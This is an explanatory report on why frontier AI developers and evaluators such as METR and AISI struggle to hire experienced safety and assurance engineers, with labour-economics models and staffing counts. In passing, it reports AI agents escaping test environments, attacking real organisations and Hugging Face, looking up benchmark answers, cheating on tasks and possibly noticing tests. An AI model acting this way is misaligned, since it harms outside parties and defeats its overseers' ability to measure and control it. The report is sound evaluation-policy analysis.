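# The shortage of experienced safety and assurance engineers at frontier AI developers

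## What safety and assurance engineers do at a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before a developer releases a model, some of its staff try to find out what harm the model could do or help someone do, and whether the protections around it hold. Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance engineer is anyone who does this work, whatever their job title.

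External evaluators do some of the same work. They include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and an independent research organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Several evaluators say that people with enough experience for this work are very hard to hire. Judging that claim requires knowing which parts of the work benefit from experience.

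### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether someone could use it to break into company networks. A full assessment would cover other dangers too, but the steps are much the same. Time for this work is short. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) allows one to two weeks for a round of quick automated tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for the most thorough studies.

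Staff first write a risk model that describes who the attacker is, what obstacle that person faces, and which model ability would remove it. From this they derive thresholds, the levels of ability that should trigger extra protection. A capable newcomer can collect past attacks and lay out their stages, but knowing which stage holds real attackers back usually comes from having worked on real attacks, and the details are often highly sensitive. AISI found that scores vary greatly from one branch of hacking to another, so a low score on one branch does not show that a model offers attackers little. A newcomer might test only one branch and draw that conclusion anyway.

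Engineers next choose evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. Automated question sets take few resources and cover a lot of ground. Agent tests give the model tools and let it work through many steps on its own. Experts can probe a model by hand, and researchers can compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. AISI starts with the tests that need the fewest resources and moves to more demanding ones when the results look worrying or surprising. A newcomer can run an existing test suite, but deciding whether an odd result justifies weeks of expert time takes experience.

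Relying on a well-known public test at this point is a mistake, because the model may be able to look up the answers. Cybench, for instance, is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. Contestants post their solutions after such competitions. When CAISI searched its records of Cybench runs in 2025, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the solution on the web, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had.

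Engineers then build the tasks and the environment in which the model will attempt them. A newcomer can set up the machines, write a task and confirm that the software runs. An experienced engineer also solves the task by the intended route before any model sees it, and considers what a model stronger than last year's might try. AISI is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route after an incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, and one tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. In some runs, a faulty task prompt had led the agent to believe that there was no permitted solution. AISI had also left internet access open because of a risk judgement it had made for earlier models and had not revisited quickly enough.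 The day after AISI discovered the incident, a misconfiguration at the testing firm Irregular let OpenAI models reach the public internet, where they exploited a real domain, CyberScoop reported.

Experienced people can still make such errors. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A specialist security company helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router fault still let the tested models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

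Once the environment is ready, engineers try to get the model to show its full ability, so that a low score doesn't understate what it can do. This work is called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, change settings, train the model further and build scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working. A newcomer can go through that list, but deciding when to stop is harder because, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, a pass rate alone doesn't show what more engineering effort would add. Elicitation can also make the score too high if an engineer tunes the scaffolding on the same tasks that produce the final score. An experienced colleague will immediately ask whether the practice tasks and the test tasks were separate.

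An engineer then has to read the logs, which record everything the model wrote and did. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a model that did unexpectedly badly on hacking puzzles. They read some of the failed runs and found the model declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway, so the score reflected reluctance as well as skill. They then searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed clear refusals that were worded differently. A newcomer can write that search, but a more experienced engineer also reads a sample of the runs it didn't flag.

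False passes are just as common a worry. CAISI found a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, told to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw, flooded it with random data instead, and the automatic scorer recorded a success. The treatment of such cases can change a result by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time:

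| How METR treated runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR regarded none of these figures as robust. Its staff instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion was reasonable, but it depended on their judgement, and a newcomer following the standard method would have simply reported 11 hours.

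Earlier tests often switch off the model's protections to see what it can do, but the protections also need testing before a release. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Newcomers can replay known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, but finding a new one takes patience and a good deal of practice. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate doesn't measure the share of attackers stopped, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and tightens the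 limits on those it considers risky, so a tester has to attack all the layers of protection together.

Engineers then have to turn the test results into an argument. Some developers write a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The public is more familiar with the system card, in which a developer reports its tests at release. A newcomer can draft the methods and tables, but stating what the tests support takes experience. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reported roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also said that its alignment tests are limited because the model may notice that it is being tested.

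An author can overstate or understate the Zero Energy result. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, but this doesn't show that they can break into any well-defended company, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were present, and the router fault had given the models a head start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's description of the start as a "position of assumed compromise". Nor does the result show the most the models can do, since better scaffolding or a bigger budget might improve on it.

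A reviewer who did not run the tests should examine the argument before anyone acts on it. A careful beginner can trace each number back to its log, but a good reviewer also looks for what nobody tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "abstraction errors", such as treating a sound test of one model as proof about the whole company, when a model used only internally can also cause harm. Only the developer knows some of the facts a reviewer needs. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that the measured results were not misleading.

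The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In the summer of 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that level after preliminary tests of Astra, and it delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported instead that the model had reached critical hacking abilities. Executives under pressure can make the same mistake, or the more dangerous one of assuming that a model lacks a capability because tests did not find it. A newcomer can prepare the figures for the release meeting, but someone with standing has to correct the executives who misread them.

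### Jobs that headcounts run together

Published counts of "safety staff" combine several jobs. Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave better or study how they work inside, and may never work on a particular release. Evaluation engineers build the test tasks and environments, run the tests and read the logs. Safeguards engineers build defenses against misuse, and some of them work mainly on attacking those defenses. Evidence reviewers run few or no tests themselves and judge whether other people's results support the claims based on them.

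External evaluators may also do any of this work. A METR progress report lists both a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol and reviews of companies' own risk assessments (METR, 2026). METR tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information, and that the exercise should not be considered formal oversight.

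The mix of roles matters because one kind of worker cannot always replace another. A company could add ten researchers who study the insides of models to its safety headcount and still have nobody who would notice a badly configured router. Wider counts combine even more kinds of work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put employment in the country's AI assurance sector at about 12,500, but that sector includes bias audits and governance tools, and the figure does not show how many of those people could test a frontier model.

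### What "shortage" can mean

Economists have argued about shortages of technical staff since the 1950s, and much of the argument has been about what "shortage" means. *Occupational Labor Shortages* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines it as a sustained state of the market in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the going pay and conditions. In this situation, which can be called a vacancy shortage, employers offer what others offer but can't find suitable people to fill their open posts. The shortage can be limited to part of an occupation. For example, the book notes that a new tool and die maker may be a poor substitute for an experienced one, so employers can be short of experienced workers while beginners look for work. Official statistics would not show this shortage because they count the whole occupation together.

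*Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) attributes the persistent shortage of American engineers and scientists to a lag in pay. In principle, pay should rise until the vacancies disappear, but employers take time to notice that they must pay more, and contracts slow them down further. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, pay stays below the level needed to fill the vacancies.

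Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, modelled many linked markets, but a single market shows the idea. Let *X* be the number of vacancies and *p* the level of pay. Pay rises by *kX* per year, where *k* measures how fast employers react. Each extra unit of pay removes *s* vacancies by attracting workers and deterring some employers. Demand at unchanged pay grows by *e* posts a year, so vacancies change at the rate *e* − *skX*. Starting from zero, they rise towards *e*/(*sk*) and stay there as long as demand keeps growing, while the annual rise in pay approaches *e*/*s*.

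The speed *k* at which employers react affects the number of vacancies but not the long-run rise in pay. If they reacted twice as fast, half as many posts would be vacant, but pay would settle into the same yearly rise. Fast-rising pay is therefore good evidence that demand is growing, but poor evidence of how many posts are open. Supply also lags because training takes years, and Freeman and Salzman describe a later model in which that delay produces cycles in pay and enrolment.

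People also speak of a shortage when there are fewer workers than society needs, whether or not any employer is trying to hire them. In assurance, this would be a safety shortfall, meaning fewer people than safety requires. Arrow and Capron objected to this usage. In a passage that Barnow and colleagues reprint, they wrote that such speakers were really complaining of "a shortage of demand". Barnow and colleagues leave this usage out of their definition but think a country should still ask whether it likes what the market produces.

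A hypothetical company shows how much the meanings of "shortage" can differ. It releases six models a year, and by its own risk models each release needs 120 person-weeks of assurance work, for a total of 720. Its twelve assurance engineers each work 45 weeks a year, for a total of 540. All twelve posts are filled, the company advertises no others, and pay is flat, so there is no vacancy shortage and no lag. Yet the company is short 180 person-weeks, the work of four people, so it runs fewer tests or reads fewer logs. If the company then creates four posts and fills them at the going rate, the safety shortfall disappears. If the posts stay empty, they reveal a vacancy shortage that no statistic could have detected the year before.

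The weak point of the example is the figure of 120, which somebody had to choose. A US government commission on nursing in the 1980s rejected clinical need as a measure of shortage because it found no objective way to quantify that need. Measuring a safety shortfall also requires a standard of adequate work, and developers, evaluators and regulators may each prefer a different one. Barnow and colleagues observe that employers sometimes gain from claiming a shortage, for instance when they want more visas for foreign workers, and sometimes from denying one. Arrow and Capron remarked on "how little direct evidence is available", and *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, took up the line half a century later.

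### Four views

On the first view, developers and evaluators would hire more senior staff if they could find them. Senior staff here means people with enough experience to choose what to test, work without supervision and supervise others. These jobs could go unfilled even if many junior people applied.

Others hold that there are too few posts. On this view, people with the skills already work in security firms, safety-critical industries and elsewhere, but developers have chosen to keep their assurance teams small relative to the size of the company. If so, these developers resemble the invented company above, which has a safety shortfall but few vacancies.

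A third group expects AI systems to do much of the work before any training programme could produce experienced engineers. Models already scan logs for refusals and cheating, though Dubois and colleagues still want people to check the scanners.

Another view is that AI developers should staff assurance the way aviation and nuclear power do, with a written competence framework for each role that lists the knowledge, skill and experience required and explains how to check that a person has them. The UK government has moved towards this with plans for a skills framework and, later, professional certification or registration.

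## The view that there are too few experienced people

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but could not find enough people. A Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), puts METR's staff at 35 and its highest advertised salary at $503,000.

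Money does seem to be available. Business Standard reports that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, which would last about four years even if METR paid all 35 people that top salary. Barnes is therefore describing a vacancy shortage. However, Barnes doesn't give the number of open posts or rejected applicants in either account, and an employer can define a suitable candidate more narrowly than the work requires.

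Barnes also said that METR could not do all the necessary work, and that a rational society would spend a larger share of its AI investment on governance, safety evaluation and risk research. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, told Business Insider that the lack of people already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally. Parikh would like the field to be ten times larger.

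The work is growing. In 2026 METR assessed the risk of unauthorised AI agents at four developers. With Redwood Research, another nonprofit, it also investigated how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Stronger models also take more effort to test. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left an estimate of 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Somebody has to write harder tasks before the next model arrives. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update that November, lists eleven contributors, equal to nearly a third of METR's headcount in August.

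A few years earlier, in a forum comment from about 2024, Barnes called METR "somewhat capacity constrained" but considered developers' willingness to share access and information the bigger bottleneck. Barnes thought it would be misleading to conclude that developers wanted outside evaluation but found nobody able to do it. Some useful steps would have taken little of METR's time, such as commenting on a developer's draft safety policy or having one METR employee observe its processes. Developers have since given METR more access. OpenAI answered METR's checklist for GPT-5, and Anthropic let METR conduct a months-long investigation inside the company. METR needs staff to use each new kind of access, which may explain why staffing has become the bigger bottleneck.

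METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more employees of AI companies might join METR if a clear system of regulation existed, and that the field could then grow very quickly. This fits poorly with the view that experienced people don't exist. Painter seems to think that a good number of them work for developers and need a reason to leave, even though METR pays close to what the companies pay and only doesn't offer stock. METR can't fill its posts in either case, but the difference matters a great deal to the field as a whole, because someone who moves from OpenAI to METR fills one post and may open another.

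AISI recruits from the same group. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, Bloom advertises for research scientists and engineers to join a team at the institute, and says its more senior staff are more likely to be people who could work at a frontier developer and have chosen not to. The advertisement is weak evidence of a shortage, because it shows only that a team wants people. The remark about senior staff is more useful, because it means that the people AISI would find hardest to replace are also the ones a developer could most easily hire away. Pay is only part of the attraction. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser moving to AI companies in 2026, and suggests that access to what happens inside the companies may tempt them even more than money. Few of those recruits will run evaluations, but evaluators have at least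 as much reason to want that access.

One new organisation has grown much faster than METR. In August 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* announced that Resolution, which works on automating alignment research, had raised $160 million and was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months. METR had about 30 people that April, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, some three years after it became independent. Resolution grew partly by merging with another group, Timaeus, which added nobody to the field, and it does research rather than release testing. Its growth is still some evidence that AI safety organisations can recruit quickly, but it also leaves fewer experienced people for METR and AISI to hire.

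### How a lack of supervisors limits hiring

MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, has asked a wider range of employers about hiring. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field. They included funders, think tanks, AI developers, nonprofits, safety companies and government bodies. Most interviews covered technical work, and fewer covered policy.

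MATS describes the result as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", so it doesn't count how many interviewees said each thing. Employers outside MATS's circle had little chance of being interviewed. MATS also has an interest in the subject, since it trains people for these employers and invited donations in the same post. But its main finding is that organisations can't absorb the many talented juniors entering the field, which is awkward for a training programme.

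The obstacle is supervision, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. In assurance work, someone more experienced has to check a junior's log searches and look for ways out of a junior's test network before a model finds them. This takes time from the senior's own assessments. An organisation that hires juniors faster than its seniors can check their work will run more tests without knowing which results to trust.

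Employers look for people who can set a research agenda, work with almost no supervision and contribute straight away. MATS calls this hyper-selectivity. Each employer has good reason to hire this way, particularly because a junior it trains for three years may then leave for a competitor. But when most employers do it, juniors can't get the jobs in which they would become senior. MATS's interviewees also expect demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes it over, which would remove some of the jobs in which people now learn.

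Employers also have to recognise experience. According to MATS, the best evidence for a candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews or publications, is that someone on the team has worked with them or that a trusted colleague with an established reputation strongly recommends them. This preference is understandable, because a bad hire uses up supervision that the organisation can't spare. But an engineer who has spent fifteen years certifying aircraft software will usually have no such recommendation. When employers report a shortage of experienced people, they may partly mean a shortage of people whose experience they can vouch for. MATS interviewed employers and funders, so its findings can't distinguish between the two.

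Production engineers at frontier AI developers turn safety research into systems that run inside a product. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS reports that developers fill these posts largely from their own engineering workforce, because those engineers already know the company's systems and standards. Outsiders have a better chance at safety research posts, particularly if they have expertise in an area such as language model evaluation.

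This finding weakens the scarcity view for one kind of job and supports it for another. A developer with a large engineering staff can retrain its own senior software engineers as safeguards engineers instead of waiting for the outside market. METR and AISI don't have that supply of engineers. People outside the developers can't get the experience either, since MATS says that this production work can't be studied anywhere else.

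### Why experience takes time to acquire

Much of the evidence that people could use to learn to judge frontier models is private. After an investigation at Anthropic, for example, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, and that METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. A student can read the conclusion and learn the method in outline, but can't examine the evidence, form a judgement and compare it with METR's, which is how people usually learn to review such work.

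Beginners can learn much of the craft on their own by downloading a model, building scaffolding for it, reading its logs and trying to break its safeguards. Those who have done a lot of this will need less teaching. They won't learn the parts that depend on access, such as knowing which internal tests to ask a developer about or what its answers have left out. Experience also goes out of date quickly, as AISI found in July 2026 when it relied on an old judgement about internet access.

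Employers also want several abilities in the same person. In 2024 METR advertised for someone to lead the building of evaluations, and asked for leadership, engineering talent and a good sense of research direction. The last included weighing how informative an evaluation would be against the effort of building and running it, and accurately estimating how hard things are and how long they will take. Each of these abilities is common enough among senior engineers or senior researchers, but far fewer people have all of them. But advertisements tend to describe an ideal candidate, and METR may well have hired someone who fell short of it.

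Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this into a general argument about benchmarks, the sets of test questions on which people compare models. Let θ be the difficulty of a question and *c* the capability of the best current models. Let *z*, between 0 and 1, measure how far the question has leaked into training data or how far developers have tuned their models to it. The question's power to tell models apart is then

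*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where φ is a function that peaks when its argument is zero. If every model answers a question correctly, the question doesn't distinguish them, and the same is true if every model fails. As *c* rises, old questions lose their value and someone has to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang then assume that the cost of writing a question climbs ever more steeply with its difficulty, because fewer and fewer people are able to write it.

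The argument that questions become less useful over time is convincing, and METR's trouble with Claude Opus 4.6 is an example. However, the scarcity of experienced people is an assumption of the paper's model, so the model can't be evidence for it. That evidence has to come from the paper's points about combined skills and training time, and from its limited data on pay.

Esposito and Zhang say that a writer of hard questions needs deep knowledge of a field, judgement that nobody can reduce to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. If, for illustration, one professional in ten had each of these and they were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would have all four. In reality they are related, since deep knowledge and good judgement usually develop together. One person also doesn't need to have all four. AISI, for example, drew on outside specialists for its Zero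 Energy network. The router fault that got through suggests that a divided team still needs somebody who understands the whole system, but one such person can serve several specialists.

Esposito and Zhang argue that expert evaluators need years of professional practice, which money can't shorten. That is true of a virologist or a professional hacker, but many virologists and hackers have already put in those years and now need to learn about AI systems and test design. If they can do that in three months, the supply could grow quickly, but if it takes three years, employers are right to complain. Esposito and Zhang don't measure how long it takes, which is probably the most important unknown in the argument.

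Esposito and Zhang used data on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to help train and evaluate AI. On average, these people earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour on micro1's tasks than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 percent for those in the top quarter by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials, while routine tasks paid almost no premium. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang still found that the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

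These figures show that hard evaluation tasks pay well, but they don't establish a shortage. Harder work generally pays more even where plenty of people can do it, and temporary work often pays more per hour because it is insecure. The figures compare kinds of task rather than years, so they don't show whether pay is rising. They also don't cover anyone hired to lead an assessment of an unreleased model, who would need different skills from a lawyer grading answers about statutes.

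*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a related paper on the market for human data, lists Ansari as micro1's chief executive and Esposito as its chief economist. The company earns money by supplying expert evaluators, so it also has a commercial interest in customers believing that such people are scarce and worth paying for. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but they are hard to check because *The Benchmark Ceiling* cites a manuscript still in preparation as the source of the dataset.

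Another result in the same paper suggests that there is too little demand for evaluators. Esposito and Zhang assume that whoever builds a good benchmark captures only a fraction of its value to society, because competitors, regulators and the public benefit from it too. A private producer will therefore spend less on evaluation than would be best for society. If so, there are too few evaluators partly because nobody has offered to pay for more.

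### How fast the group could grow

A small calculation illustrates how much the supervision limit could matter. Its numbers are all invented, because MATS gives no figure for the limit.

Suppose the field has 20 senior assurance engineers, and each supervises three juniors for three years. If the juniors' start dates are spread evenly, one junior per senior finishes training each year. Half of those who finish become seniors, which adds 50 percent to the senior group annually. The group therefore grows by 30 percent a year if 20 percent of seniors leave annually, and by only 10 percent if 40 percent leave. Meanwhile, the number of seniors employers want doubles every year.

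| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seniors wanted | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Seniors available if 20% leave each year | 20 | 26 | 34 | 44 |
| Seniors available if 40% leave each year | 20 | 22 | 24 | 27 |

After three years employers would have 44 of the 160 seniors they wanted, or 27 if seniors left at the higher rate. More generally, if each senior supervises *j* juniors for *T* years, a share *p* of those juniors become seniors, and a share *q* of seniors leave each year, the number of seniors grows at a yearly rate of *jp*/*T* − *q*. More money helps only if it changes one of those four quantities.

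The calculation assumes that every senior, even one just promoted, has a junior who is about to qualify, which overstates supply. If each senior instead takes on one junior a year and waits three years for that junior to qualify, growth settles at about 17 percent a year, or about 5 percent when 40 percent leave.

In other respects it is pessimistic. Nobody has shown that demand for senior staff doubles every year. METR found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months over six years, but a model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily take twice as many people to assess. If demand grew by 30 percent a year, no gap would open in the first case. Training time matters just as much. If training took 15 months of supervision instead of three years, the number of seniors would double every year, matching the assumed growth in demand.

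The calculation also leaves out people who arrive already experienced. With 20 percent leaving, about 29 such recruits a year would be enough to reach 160 seniors after three years, provided they could supervise juniors from the start. That is more people than the whole senior group at the beginning, but few compared with the number working in security, software and safety engineering. Whether such hiring would work depends on how much of the recruits' experience carries over.

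### When headcount is the limit

MATS itself reports a finding that doesn't fit the scarcity view. Some larger, well-established organisations had the capacity to grow, including enough people who could supervise, but internal rules on headcount allocation stopped them from hiring.

MATS presents this as a contrast to the more common pattern of hyper-selective hiring, and someone who holds the scarcity view could point out that a few bureaucratic employers don't explain METR's difficulties. But those few employers could still account for a large share of jobs, because one large employer can have more posts than a dozen small nonprofits. MATS doesn't name the organisations or say how many posts the rules affected, so it is impossible to tell how much of the field this covers.

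Headcount limits can also cause a shortage of experienced people later. In the calculation above, with 20 percent of seniors leaving each year, each senior has to supervise at least 1.2 juniors to keep the senior group at its present size. If a hiring freeze limits each senior to one junior, the group shrinks from 20 to about 18 after three years. Managers who then try to hire more senior staff will find too few on the market and may sincerely blame the shortage on supply. Lifting the freeze would let them take on juniors immediately, but the first of those juniors wouldn't be ready to supervise for another three years.

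## The view that developers choose to employ too few

Some critics think the staffing problem results mostly from developers' decisions about money and priorities, such as hiring freezes. In their view, frontier developers could employ many more assurance engineers but prefer to spend on larger models, products and sales. This could be true even though METR struggles to hire, because a developer, unlike METR, has a large engineering department to draw on and decides how often it releases a model.

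### The Glass.ai count

The main statistic behind this view comes from the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), who looked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Of the more than 11,000 people these developers employed, 373 (about 3.4 percent) worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

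The companies had declined to give their own numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. According to the full column in Mint, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff doing safety-related work, such as aligning models with human values, keeping them secure or preventing them from driving users into psychosis. Its count included fellows on temporary contracts, people with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

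This method could miss many people. Engineers are hard to find if they have no LinkedIn profile or list only an employer and a generic title. Someone who builds training systems and spends half the week on safeguards may not mention the safeguards. Olson accepts that the count probably leaves out some relevant staff. But it could also include people who add little to an assessment. Bug bounty participants usually work outside the company, and a fellow may leave after a few months, so neither fits well in a count of full-time staff. People may also describe their work as safety on their profiles because employers and colleagues think well of it.

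All three companies that replied said the estimate was too low. Anthropic said safety is embedded across all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of its people whose day job is reducing the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. Google DeepMind said safety had always been a top priority and that an extensive team across the company contributed to it. None of the three supplied another figure, and xAI didn't respond.

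Anthropic's objection is plausible, because a search of public profiles will be least reliable for a company that spreads its safety staff across teams. But the work Anthropic describes includes far more than assurance. Someone who protects the company's servers from thieves, for example, may reduce the risks of advanced AI without ever testing a model. Anthropic's reply could therefore be entirely accurate even if its assurance staff is small.

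It also isn't clear how much a correction would change the argument. If Glass.ai found only one in three of the people it was looking for, the true total would be 1,119, or about 10 percent of 11,000. Critics and developers could still disagree about whether that is too low, and they would need some other standard to settle it.

Olson argues that the secrecy suggests safety may not be the priority the companies claim. This seems a weak inference, since a company might hide the size of any team from its competitors. Still, companies that withhold the numbers can't expect outsiders to believe them when they say an estimate is far too low.

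### What developers disclose about their safety teams

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked developers a more exact question. Its survey, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), invited each company to name its teams for technical safety research, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. The instructions told companies to count each person once, by primary team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Five companies returned the survey:

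| Company | Teams named in the answer | Technical staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Several under its heads of safety systems and alignment, including preparedness, dangerous capability evaluations and interpretability | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | No number |
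| Z.ai | Safety Center, which works on product safety | 10 or more |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | No number |

The only company to give a number was Z.ai, a Chinese developer that received an overall grade of D-, so its openness on this point is weak evidence of the strength of its safety work. OpenAI's answer is more useful than a bare list of research groups because it separates dangerous capability evaluations from interpretability, the study of how models work inside. It shows that OpenAI has people assigned to testing, but not how many.

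Anthropic could have objected here too that counting people by primary team leaves out those who do safety work on other teams. It could also have given the number and explained whom the count left out. The survey offered the companies a definition, so the difficulty of deciding who counts can't fully explain the missing numbers.

The institute's finding on xAI is harsher. A panel of seven outside experts gave the company an overall F, and the index reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI did not return the survey, so there would be little evidence of its staff even if it employed many. But one reviewer also saw "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which included no data on whether its models could do AI research, and reviewers found that its safety framework gave nobody clear authority to make decisions. These gaps fit a very small team better than a large undisclosed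 one, but they don't show whether xAI had tried to hire.

If xAI has almost no safety team, the average of 3.4 percent understates the share at the other three companies and greatly overstates it at xAI.

### What a better measure would count

Safety staff can become a smaller share of a company's headcount because it hires more salespeople, even if no one is taken off safety assessments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI within about a year.

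The share of employees who work on assurance can be misleading because it doesn't account for how many models a developer releases. A hypothetical developer has 1,000 employees, 40 of them in assurance, and releases 5 models a year. Two years later it has 3,000 employees, 90 of them in assurance, so the share has fallen from 4 to 3 percent. If it still releases 5 models a year, the number of assurance staff per release has risen from 8 to 18, which is a large improvement. If it now releases 15, the number has fallen to 6.

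OpenAI's recent experience suggests that the number of safety staff a developer needs depends a good deal on how often it releases models. In a July 2026 memo reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff that demands on safety were increasing. He said that much faster model training and much shorter release cycles had created bigger safety coordination problems than ever before. A safety team that stayed the same size through this period would have had less time for each model.

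Headcount is also a poor guide to what a team achieves. Olson mentions that a core team of about a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that earned Google DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. Olson uses the example to show that technology companies get a lot of publicity from small humanitarian projects, but it also shows that a small group can do important work if it has the right people and enough computing power. Even a very good team's release testing has to be repeated, though, because somebody has to read the logs of every new model.

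A better measure would count the person-weeks of assurance work behind each release, broken down into building tests, running them, attacking safeguards and reviewing the evidence. It would also show how many of those weeks came from senior staff and list the tests that engineers planned but dropped for lack of people or time. An outsider could use that list to begin to estimate a safety shortfall without agreeing on what share of staff should work on safety.

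The companies' own hiring records are the most useful evidence of whether a shortfall came from choice, which even these figures wouldn't show. Suppose the head of an evaluation team asks for 20 posts. If management approves five and the team fills all five, the limit is the budget. If management approves all 20 and the team fills only five, people are scarce, or the company is offering too little or rejecting people who could do the job. The developers included no such hiring figures in their replies to Olson or their survey answers to the institute.

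### When a developer closes a safety team

Critics often point to the teams OpenAI has closed. In 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company achieve its safety goals.

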